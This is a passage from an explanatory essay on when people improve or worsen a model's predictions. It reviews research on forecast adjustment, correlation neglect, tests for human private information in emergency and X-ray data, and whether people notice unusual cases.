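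Finally, people have to leave most predictions alone, and in business they often don't. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that forecasters at four companies adjusted 75% of more than 60,000 statistical forecasts. If a reviewer in the running example overrode 750 of the 1,000 predictions, she could gain 400 points by catching all 50 anomalies, but she would lose 1,400 on the 700 false alarms. This comparison overstates the loss, because many real adjustments are small and would lose less than 2 points each. Still, Goodwin and Fildes report in a conference abstract on about 147,000 forecasts that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only around half of the products.

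This is partly because people also adjust forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Petropoulos and colleagues list motives such as matching a forecast to a budget or a target from senior managers, or gaining a sense of ownership over a black-box forecast. People also mistake random ups and downs for real changes. None of these causes is stronger when a case is anomalous, so they add false alarms without helping people catch many more anomalies.

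### Giving the model the same weight every time

So far the person has either overridden a prediction or left it alone. Many people instead form their own estimate and settle somewhere between it and the model's. If they give their own estimate a weight of *w*, the result is

final prediction = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × model's prediction

The adjustment *d* is then *w* times the gap between the two estimates, so the person adjusts every prediction they disagree with. The weight should be high when the person knows something that is missing from the model's inputs, and close to zero otherwise.

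Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026) that people tend to give an algorithm's advice nearly the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information, a habit they call *naïve advice weighting*. In their first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They relied too much on the algorithm when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. The researchers found that this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

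A shopkeeper might forecast sales by averaging her own estimates with a model's. She has no special knowledge of nine products. The model predicts sales of 100 for each, she guesses 80, and the true figure is 102. Her average of 90 raises the error from 2 to 12. She knows that a school has placed a large order for a tenth product. The model again predicts 100, she estimates 160, and the true figure is 158. Her average of 130 cuts the error from 58 to 28, but her own estimate alone would have cut it to 2.

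| Method | Total error on ten products |
|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's own estimates | 200 |
| Equal weights every time | 136 |
| Model alone | 76 |
| Model for nine products, shopkeeper for the tenth | 20 |

The model reduced the shopkeeper's error from 200 to 136, so she might well feel that it has helped her. But she would have done better by copying the model every time, even though she uses valuable private information to improve a prediction that badly needed it.

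Two changes to the task helped Balakrishnan's participants. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. This makes sense, because people who don't know what a model includes can't tell which of their own facts it leaves out. A third experiment cut error by 34% by discouraging people from averaging and encouraging them to use only their private information when departing from the algorithm. For the shopkeeper, this means starting from 100 and estimating how much the school's order adds, without first making her own guess.

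Giving the person's forecast the same weight in every case can reduce error if the person's errors and the model's errors tend to fall on opposite sides of the truth, because averaging cancels some of them. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen cite a 2011 case study by Philip Hans Franses in which a simple average of expert and model forecasts was the most accurate option. A fixed weight becomes a problem when one of the two is much more accurate than the other, but which one changes from case to case. People assume this situation when they expect a person to correct the model on unfamiliar cases.

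*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives a set of examples that show how much the pattern of weights matters. In every example, two types of case are equally common, the average loss is 0.75 for the person alone and 0.50 for the model alone, and the average weight on the person is one half.

| Person's loss on each type | Model's loss on each type | Weight on the person | Loss together |
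|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the person has more weight where they are worse than the model, and the pair does worse than either alone. In the second row, the weights favour whichever is better on each type, but the pair still does worse than the model. The pair achieves complementarity only in the third row, where the weights are the same as in the second but the person and the model differ more in what they are good at. A weight of one half on both types would give a loss of 0.625 in all three rows.

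Donahue and colleagues assume that on any one type of case, a person and a model together can do no better than the more accurate of the two, which rules out gains from their errors cancelling. Under that assumption, combining their predictions with a constant weight can never produce complementarity, where the pair has lower overall error than either alone. Any benefit has to come from knowing which of them to trust on each type of case.

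Studies that report only an average weight therefore leave out what matters most here. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) analysed an eight-month forecasting tournament on world politics and economics, in which only some participants could see a model's predictions. The researchers estimated that these participants gave an average weight of 0.86 to their own prior views. The estimate is indirect because it uses the other group's forecasts as a stand-in for those views. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants moved about 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. So people don't seem to give advice the same weight in every task. More usefully, Abeliuk's team found that only the best forecasters trusted the models in the cases where the models could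 be expected to do well.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people respond too little to confident AI predictions, and that overconfidence in their own information explains more of this than a low opinion of the AI does. If that holds generally, publishing a model's excellent track record will only partly correct the underresponse.

### Counting the same evidence twice

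A person who knows how accurate the model is can still make errors by treating their own judgement and the model's prediction as independent when both rely on overlapping evidence. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of patients who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. If only one assessment is available and it flags the patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

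Now suppose that both flags come from the same smudge on the same X-ray, so that the model flags a patient whenever the doctor does. The second flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the model's agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1%.

An ideal reasoner would not make this mistake. Extra advice would never make her predictions worse on average, because she would choose the best way to use it, and ignoring it is always an option. She could still be misled in a particular case. She would also have to know how reliable the advice is and how much it overlaps with what she already knows. Real people can't rely on this guarantee, because they don't know those things and don't choose the best possible rule for using the advice.

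For squared error and similar penalties, Amin and colleagues prove that the effect of advice is the difference between two quantities:

gain from the model = value of the model's new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information from the model is never negative, but a person can misuse it. If the loss from misuse is larger than that value, the person does worse with the model than without it.

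They then apply this to correlation neglect. The person and the model each estimate a quantity by averaging equally good clues. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each estimate is but treats the two as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose a doctor has ten clues, λ is two-thirds, and everyone starts with a rough expectation as informative as ten clues. The table gives the average squared error, calculated with the formulas of Amin and colleagues and scaled so that the rough expectation alone has an error of 1.

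| Model's clues (shared with the doctor) | Doctor alone | Model alone | Doctor with model, double-counting | Doctor with model, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 9 (6) | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 12 (8) | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

The weak model makes the doctor slightly less accurate, although it includes a clue she lacks. She gives its estimate a weight of 13%, when the ideal is about 6%. She would have done better with a lower weight, so giving a model little weight is not in itself a mistake. When the model has nine clues, the pair is more accurate than either the doctor or the model alone. When it has 12, the pair is still more accurate than the doctor alone, but less accurate than the model alone.

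The last row is most relevant to whether people can correct a model. The doctor has two clues that the model lacks, and an ideal reasoner would use them to cut the model's error from 0.455 to 0.438. If she counts the clues she shares with the model twice, she instead raises the error to 0.469, making the prediction worse despite her extra information. This may be one reason the experts in Meehl's and Sawyer's comparisons, who often had extra information, seldom beat the rules.

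The general results follow the same pattern:

- If overlap is below one half, a model of any quality helps a person who double-counts.
- If overlap is above one half, a weak model hurts that person and a strong enough one helps. In the doctor's case the model needs at least seven clues.
- If overlap is very high, the pair never beats both of its members. For the doctor this happens above 75%.
- Whatever the overlap, once the model is good enough it does better alone than with a person who double-counts.

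The overlap falls when the model gets a new kind of input that the person doesn't have, such as data from a new sensor. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what people miss, which would have a similar effect. A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it improves by taking in more clues from the same pool, such as old medical records, the new clues include familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportion as before.

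These are theorems about an idealised person, so their thresholds shouldn't be applied to a real hospital. The framework also assumes that the person knows how accurate the model is, which is uncertain when a case is unlike the training data. A doctor who weights the model by its accuracy on familiar patients will trust it too much on a patient unlike those it was trained on, even if she never counts a clue twice.

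Some evidence suggests that professionals make both kinds of mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which radiologists worked with or without AI predictions and with or without contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from AI predictions to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and not allowing for the correlation between the two.

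The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reach a similar result in their later study. The best policy they found automates the cases where the AI is confident and sends uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added a negligible benefit.

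Showing people only the cases where the AI is unsure removes most of the false alarms, but it helps with unfamiliar cases only if the AI's confidence drops on them. Meehl's table still gives the professor with the broken leg a 90% chance of going to the cinema, so nobody would check that prediction.

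## How can one tell whether a person knows something the model does not?

The contests between experts and statistical rules suggested that a person can have useful information and still predict no better than a rule that lacks it. So a person who is less accurate than the model on average may still have something to add.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong test

Suppose that house prices in a town depend on size and damp. A model's inputs include size but not damp. Ann and Ben also value the houses. Both underestimate how much size matters, and only Ann notices damp. The table gives prices as differences from the town's average, in thousands of pounds.

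| House | True price | Model | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, dry | +40 | +30 | +20 | +10 |
| Large, damp | +20 | +30 | 0 | +10 |
| Small, dry | −20 | −30 | 0 | −10 |
| Small, damp | −40 | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Average error | | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Ann and Ben have the same average error, and both do worse than the model. But Ann values a dry house at 20 more than a damp one of the same size, which is the true difference. Adding 10 to the model's figure when Ann's valuation is high for the size, and subtracting 10 when it is low, gives the right price for every house. Ben's valuations can't improve the model's figures.

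The example follows one in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), where the outcome is the sum of a recorded part, an unrecorded part and noise.

What separates Ann from Ben is how they value houses of the same size. More generally, if a person uses nothing beyond the recorded data, then among cases with identical records their predictions will be unrelated to the outcomes. With *X* for the recorded data, *Y* for the outcome and Ŷ for the person's prediction, statisticians write this as

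Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that *Y* and Ŷ are independent once *X* is known. If the data contradict this, the person has information that no model can get from *X*, however sophisticated the model is.

### Swapping predictions between identical cases

Alur and colleagues turn this idea into a test with four steps:

1. Pair up cases that have the same recorded data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the person's two predictions.
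3. Calculate the person's total error after the swaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the swapped predictions do at least as well as the real ones.

On average, the swaps don't change the error for someone like Ben, but they usually increase it for someone like Ann, because they attach her valuation of the dry house to the damp one. If the swapped predictions are as accurate as the real ones in only 1% of the repetitions, luck is an unlikely explanation for the person's success.

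The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which has nine inputs, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It leaves out some facts a doctor could learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers treated the decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or go home and be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

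| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Given these figures, a hospital manager might replace the doctors' judgement with the score. Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have sent home many more of the patients who didn't need a bed than the doctors did, and only slightly more of those who did need one.

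The swap test gives a reason to hesitate. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, whereas coin tosses would have done so in about 22. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the two decisions made no difference to the number of errors, mostly because doctors admitted nearly everyone.

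So the doctors knew something that the nine inputs don't contain. But a hospital may be able to record it easily, in which case a score with a tenth input might capture it. The decision to admit could also affect the outcome, since a patient already in hospital may be more likely to have a procedure. The researchers think this problem is limited, because a specialist usually decides on the procedure and the study counts readmissions, but they don't claim to have eliminated it.

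### From identical records to indistinguishable groups

The swap test shows that doctors add information on average, but not for which patients. Looking at each set of identical patients separately could show this, but the sets are too small. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), 2,893 of the emergency patients fell into 669 sets, most with only a handful of people. The problem is worse with X-rays, since no two images are identical.

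Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with cases that look the same to a chosen class of models. The class might be eight existing programs, or every decision tree with up to five levels of yes-or-no questions. A group of cases *S* is *α-indistinguishable* if every model *f* in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

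Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The condition therefore means that within the group, every model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcomes. A set of identical records always meets the condition, with α equal to zero, because a model must give them all the same prediction.

The choice of model class affects what a successful test means. Suppose falls are common among toddlers and very old people but rare in between, and every model in the class predicts falls as a straight-line function of age. If the group has equal numbers of young and old, no such model can predict falls, but a nurse could. The nurse would appear to have extra information even when using only age, which is in the records, and a curved model would do just as well. A successful test therefore shows that the person either knows an unrecorded fact or uses recorded facts in a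 way the models can't.

The method then has three stages.

Alur and colleagues divide the cases into groups so that each case belongs to exactly one group and each group is α-indistinguishable. They call this a *multicalibrated partition*. With a few fixed models, an analyst can group the cases that get the same predictions from all of them. With an infinite class, such as all five-level trees, the researchers use an algorithm that builds one predictor from many models in the class. The algorithm is meant to produce a predictor that no single model in the class can improve on much among cases with similar predicted values. Cases with similar predicted values then form a group.

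**Find out what the person's judgement is worth in each group.** Using past cases, the analyst fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement:

prediction = γ + βŶ

Each group has its own γ and β. If the person's judgement is unrelated to the outcome in a group, β is zero and the prediction for everyone in that group is the group's average outcome.

To apply the line to a new case, one uses the recorded data to find the case's group, then puts the person's judgement into that group's formula.

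Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives a minimum for how much this helps. Within any group, and for any model *f* in the class,

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

The formula that uses the person's judgement has a lower squared error than the best model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, plus or minus 2α.

The proof uses the group's average outcome as a baseline prediction. No model in the class can beat this baseline by more than 2α, because the models' predictions hardly vary with the outcome inside the group. The line fitted to the person's judgement Ŷ beats it by Cov(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ). Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so this improvement is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

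### A doctor whose "yes" means 70%

Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease and no model can distinguish them from the rest. A model's best prediction is then 50% for everyone, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A doctor says "yes" for half the patients and "no" for the others. In the "yes" group, 70% have the disease, compared with 30% in the "no" group.

The fitted line is 0.3 + 0.4Ŷ, where Ŷ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It predicts 70% after a "yes" and 30% after a "no", so the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The covariance is the share of patients who have both the disease and a "yes", minus the share we would expect by chance, or 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. Four times its square is 0.04, so the theorem implies that the Brier score falls by at least 0.04. It falls by exactly that much, from 0.25 to 0.21.

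If the doctor could override the model, replacing its 50% with 100% or 0%, she would be completely wrong about 30% of the patients. The Brier score would rise to 0.30, which is worse than the model alone. Her judgement improves the prediction only when someone treats it as evidence and works out from past cases how strong it is.

When a person rarely says "yes", the gain is larger than the theorem guarantees. Suppose the doctor says "yes" to only 10% of the group, and 95% of those patients have the disease. The Brier score falls by 0.0225, while the theorem guarantees a fall of only 0.0081. The same applies to broken legs, which are rare but almost decisive when they occur.

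A large covariance can also show that no model in the class accounts for all the information in the doctor's judgement. For classes of yes-or-no models, Alur and colleagues prove that the covariance cannot exceed √(α/2) if some model does. A covariance of 0.10 therefore rules out such a model whenever α is below 0.02.

### The X-rays that every model got the same

The main test in the 2024 paper concerns atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The researchers compared eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. They treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well.

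All eight models said "yes" to the same 148 patients, who made up 29.6% of the sample. Within this group the models could not separate the sick from the healthy, but the radiologists could to some extent. The published percentages correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without, which gives these counts:

| | Correct "yes" (of 106) | Correct "no" (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
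| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists beat every model in this group on the paper's measure, the correlation between answers and truth, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. But two of the radiologists each gave only one more correct answer than the models, and the third gave nine fewer. Letting Radiologist 1 override the models would have corrected 18 mistakes and introduced 17.

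The radiologists' answers are still useful evidence. Radiologist 1 said "no" for 35 of these patients, 17 of whom had a collapsed lung. A "no" therefore lowers the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%, which might justify a second scan but not a confident all-clear. Using the answers this way would cut the Brier score in the group from 0.203 to 0.187, though this slightly overstates the improvement because it was measured on the same patients used to calculate the percentages.

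The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information about the patients. They must have read something in the images that the eight models missed, and another model might detect it. Using other radiologists' votes as the truth may also favour radiologists, because they could share habits of reading. The researchers found similar groups for two other conditions but had too few cases to tell for a further two.

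In another test, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A predictor built from five-level decision trees, using 33 recorded features of each photograph, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of participants. But among photographs that the predictor scored alike, people's guesses still helped identify the groups that had succeeded. The result was similar for three-level trees on the emergency-room data. The method sorted more than 5,000 possible patient records into seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added information. Trees this small are weak models, so a more complex model might find some of the same information in the records.

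### What the information is worth

Extra information is useful only if it can change a decision for the better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure its worth by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows how every signal relates to the outcome. If R(·) is the best average payoff this decision-maker can get from a set of signals, then

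value of the person's information = R(model's prediction and person's judgement) − R(model's prediction)

The running example is whether to take an umbrella. It assigns a loss of 100 to getting wet, 50 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and 0 to the other two outcomes. Taking an umbrella is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above one third.

Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of rain on each of a set of days. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50 and getting wet is a loss of 100, so it is best to take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third. Taking one every day gives an average loss of 20. A neighbour who watches the sky can split the days into two equal halves, one with an 80% chance of rain and the other with a 40% chance. She knows something the model doesn't, but both chances are above one third, so it is still best to take an umbrella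 every day, and her information is worth nothing for this decision. If she could instead split the days into halves with a 100% and a 20% chance of rain, it would be best to leave the umbrella at home on the 20% days. The average loss would fall to 10, so her information would be worth 10.

An analyst can estimate this value from data by training one predictor on the model's predictions alone and another on those predictions plus the person's judgements. The analyst then compares the payoffs from the best decisions under each. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) suggest a similar comparison that starts from the model's inputs instead of its predictions, to check whether people have private information.

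Guo and Wu's team applied the method to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the truth rather than other radiologists' opinions. For each of five models, the radiologists' written reports and the model's predictions each contained information the other lacked. This is better evidence that radiologists have something to add, because the blood tests don't depend on how anyone reads an X-ray.

In a study of deepfake videos, people failed to use much of the information they had. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that all the available information could provide, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%, whereas an ideal decision-maker with the same information would have reached at least 65%.

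The method can also distinguish between models with similar accuracy. In an experiment where 421 people estimated house prices, two AI models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the participants couldn't interpret. Its predictions could add more information to their guesses. With an explanation that highlighted where the AI could add information, this model reduced people's percentage error by 6.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the other.

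### No outcomes in a new population

All these methods learn from cases where the data, the person's judgement and the outcome are recorded. A new population has no outcomes yet, so the retail chain can't use these methods to test its expert's forecasts for its first shop abroad. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a stable distribution of cases.

The chain could apply what it learned at home, but the person's judgement may be more or less informative in the new place. Suppose a hospital in another country adopts the formula that turns the doctor's "yes" into 70% and her "no" into 30%, and half of its patients have the disease, as at home. If her answers are unrelated to the disease there, the formula raises the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.29, which is as much as it lowered the score at home. It makes no difference to the score if 60% of the patients she says "yes" to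 have the disease and 40% of those she says "no" to do. Nobody can know whether the formula improves predictions there until some outcomes are recorded.

Without outcomes, one can still see whether a person distinguishes cases that have the same records. But Ann would value damp houses lower even in a town where buyers don't mind damp. Her valuations there would look just as discerning but would be wrong.

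Outcomes can show whether a person knows something the model does not, but collecting enough of them takes time. In the emergency-room study, 100 pairs of patients were not quite enough for a conventionally significant result, since the swapped decisions did as well as the real ones about 6% of the time. With 250 pairs, or 500 patients, this happened 0.3% of the time. A hospital with 500 outcomes can test its doctors, but by then the population no longer lacks outcomes, and the hospital can also use them to fit or adjust a model.

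### When the quality of the AI is unknown

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what someone can safely do before the outcomes are known. They ask when a person gains from an AI, which is the reverse of the question so far. In their setting, the person knows how reliable their own predictions are. The person can also see how often the AI agrees with them, because AI predictions are easy to get. The person doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth, because outcomes are hard to get. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments but can run only a few.

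The person starts from their own prediction and adds a multiple of the AI's. Byun and Wilder look for a multiple that lowers the average squared error for every level of AI quality the person considers possible. Three of their results, for normally distributed quantities, show how much uncertainty about the AI's quality matters.

If the person knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them helps (Proposition 3.7).

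If the person doesn't know this, two conditions are enough to guarantee a gain (Proposition 3.4). The AI's predictions must tend to rise with the true value by at least some minimum amount, and the AI's errors must not be positively correlated with the person's. For example, the AI must not tend to guess too high when the person does.

If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain exists only when

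γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's predictions that is noise)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth (Proposition 3.6). Suppose δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. If 40% of the variation in the person's predictions is noise, the right-hand side is 0.2, and the person can safely use the AI. If only 10% is noise, the right-hand side is 0.05, and no positive weight on the AI is safe. Someone who already predicts well therefore needs an AI that is better or makes more different mistakes.

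When a person and an AI both predict a large effect, they may both be right or both be making the same mistake, and without outcomes the person can't tell which. This differs from correlation neglect because it affects even someone who reasons perfectly.

The algebra is the same whichever forecaster is human, so one could also use it to ask when a model with a known record gains from a person of unknown quality. But the result requires that known record, and in a new population the model doesn't have one either.

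### Do people and language models make the same mistakes?

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two OpenAI language models. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about real events and data, the correlation with GPT-5 was 0.963. On 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of each effect, the correlation with GPT-5-mini was 0.216. Both correlations are positive, which makes it difficult to tell whether a person knows something the model does not.

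The first figure deserves little weight, and the survey result is more believable. Answering 50% to every question gives an average squared error of 0.25, but the human and GPT-5 forecasts in this data had errors of 0.514 and 0.451. Forecasts that bad must often have been far off on the same questions, which alone would produce a high correlation.

The researchers also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task gave a negative correlation between the models' errors and people's. Telling GPT-5-mini to go against typical forecasters on the survey experiments moved the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. It also made the model's own predictions worse, raising their squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining these worse predictions with people's cut the error of the best human-only prediction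 by about 6%, compared with about 3% for the model's ordinary predictions.

Finally, Byun and Wilder tested whether a formula for combining the two forecasts carries over to a new topic. They fitted the formula on all topics but one, applied it to the remaining topic, and compared it with a formula fitted on that topic. The table gives some of the survey results, with squared errors in thousandths. The last column shows the change in agreement, measured by how much people's forecasts rise for each unit rise in the AI's.

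| Topic left out | Error of borrowed formula | Error of local formula | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 | +0.34 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 | +0.40 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 20.46 | 13.28 | +0.28 |
| Framing of issues | 12.26 | 12.01 | +0.18 |
| Gender norms | 14.03 | 14.40 | +0.43 |
| Representation | 0.06 | 0.20 | +0.77 |

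The borrowed formula had about six times the local formula's error on both immigration and race, but did slightly better on gender norms. On ForecastBench questions about prices, it had about half the local formula's error, perhaps because the borrowed formula had more data to learn from.

Anyone can calculate the agreement measure without outcomes, but it did not reliably predict these failures in the survey data. It changed most for representation, where the borrowed formula worked well, and about as much for gender norms as for race.

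## Do people notice when an input is unlike the training data?

A person doesn't need to know any outcomes to notice that a case is odd, so people could do this in a new population from the first day, before anyone can check how good the model's predictions are there. Most people assume that someone will notice an odd case, probably because the odd fact in stories like the broken leg is hard to miss.

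### One bedroom and three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments in which 3,800 people in total predicted the sale prices of New York flats, most of them with a model's help. The simpler of the two models was a short sum:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw eight facts about each flat, including the number of bedrooms, which this model does not use. Some participants also saw the formula, while others saw the model only as a black box with its prediction. In the first three experiments, some participants instead had a model with eight inputs, which the researchers had built to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test flats.

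The formula accounts for 82% of the variation in prices, but it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the flat. The researchers used this weakness to choose flats that the model would overprice. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) list the simpler model's predictions.

| Flat | Model's prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
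| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | none (invented flat) |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1,140,000 | none (invented flat) |
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 788 sq ft | $878,000 | $1,170,000 |
| 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 1,530 sq ft | $1,970,000 | $2,530,000 |

The last two flats have ordinary layouts. The model underpriced the three-bedroom flat by $560,000, slightly more than it overpriced the two-bathroom flat, although the error was a much smaller share of the price (22% against 83%). Someone looking for odd layouts would have had no reason to question the prediction for the three-bedroom flat.

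The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who practised on ten flats and saw what each had sold for. They then estimated the prices of 12 more, the last two of which were unusual. For each of the 12, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. On the ordinary flats, they were more accurate than people without a model but less accurate than the model alone. On the unusual flat with two bathrooms, they were more accurate than the model but less accurate than people without a model. So they corrected some of the model's error, but its prediction still seems to have pulled their estimates towards it.

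For the larger of the three-bathroom flats, people saw a rounded prediction of $1.5 million. Those who could also see the two-input formula made almost no correction, answering $1.48 million on average. In general, people who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people with a black box. The second experiment repeated the task with 750 new people and prices ten times lower, in case New York prices had confused the first group. The model predicted $150,000 for the same flat, and people with the two-input formula answered $146,000.

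The researchers had expected the formula to help, since a person who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 can see why the prediction is too high. They suggest two reasons why it didn't. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the flat. People who understood the formula also guessed the model's prediction more accurately, so they had a figure close to $1.5 million in mind when they set their own price.

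The last two experiments tested these ideas. In the third, 1,000 people priced all 12 flats before they saw any model, and seeing the formula then made no detectable difference to how far they corrected the model. In the fourth, 800 people did not guess the prices first, and half of them saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. Among those who saw no warning, people shown the formula again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices. People who saw the warning moved further from those prices, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

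Pointing out the odd feature therefore helped. Showing the formula still did harm when participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so distraction is the better of the two explanations. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the formula with eight inputs, the most crowded screen, were also slightly less accurate on the ordinary flats. But the researchers did not record what participants looked at or ask what they had noticed.

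Someone can notice that a flat is odd and still misjudge the model. In the first two experiments, people shown a black-box model guessed that it would predict a lower price for the three-bathroom flat than it did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that these people wrongly assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout, which suggests that they had noticed it themselves.

The message also appeared only on flats that the model overpriced, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would make a good prediction worse after a warning about a harmless oddity. These flats were invented, so nobody knows whether people lowered the price by the right amount. The participants were members of the public earning a dollar for a short task, and an estate agent might have noticed without the message that something was wrong with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

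The formula did help the researchers, who found the model's weakness by looking at the large figure for bathrooms. They were looking for a flaw and had plenty of time, while the participants were trying to price a flat. The 2018 version suggests hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, and having people make their own prediction first.

### Rare things are easy to miss

Two of the 12 flats in the first experiment were odd, but in many jobs unfamiliar cases are much rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), the share of tools that people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

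In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. This suggests that they require more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. Both habits are reasonable when almost none of the pictures contain a target. They would also make people less likely to interfere with a good model, but more likely to miss the cases where it fails.

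In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty answers that people can correct if given the chance. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their last answer.

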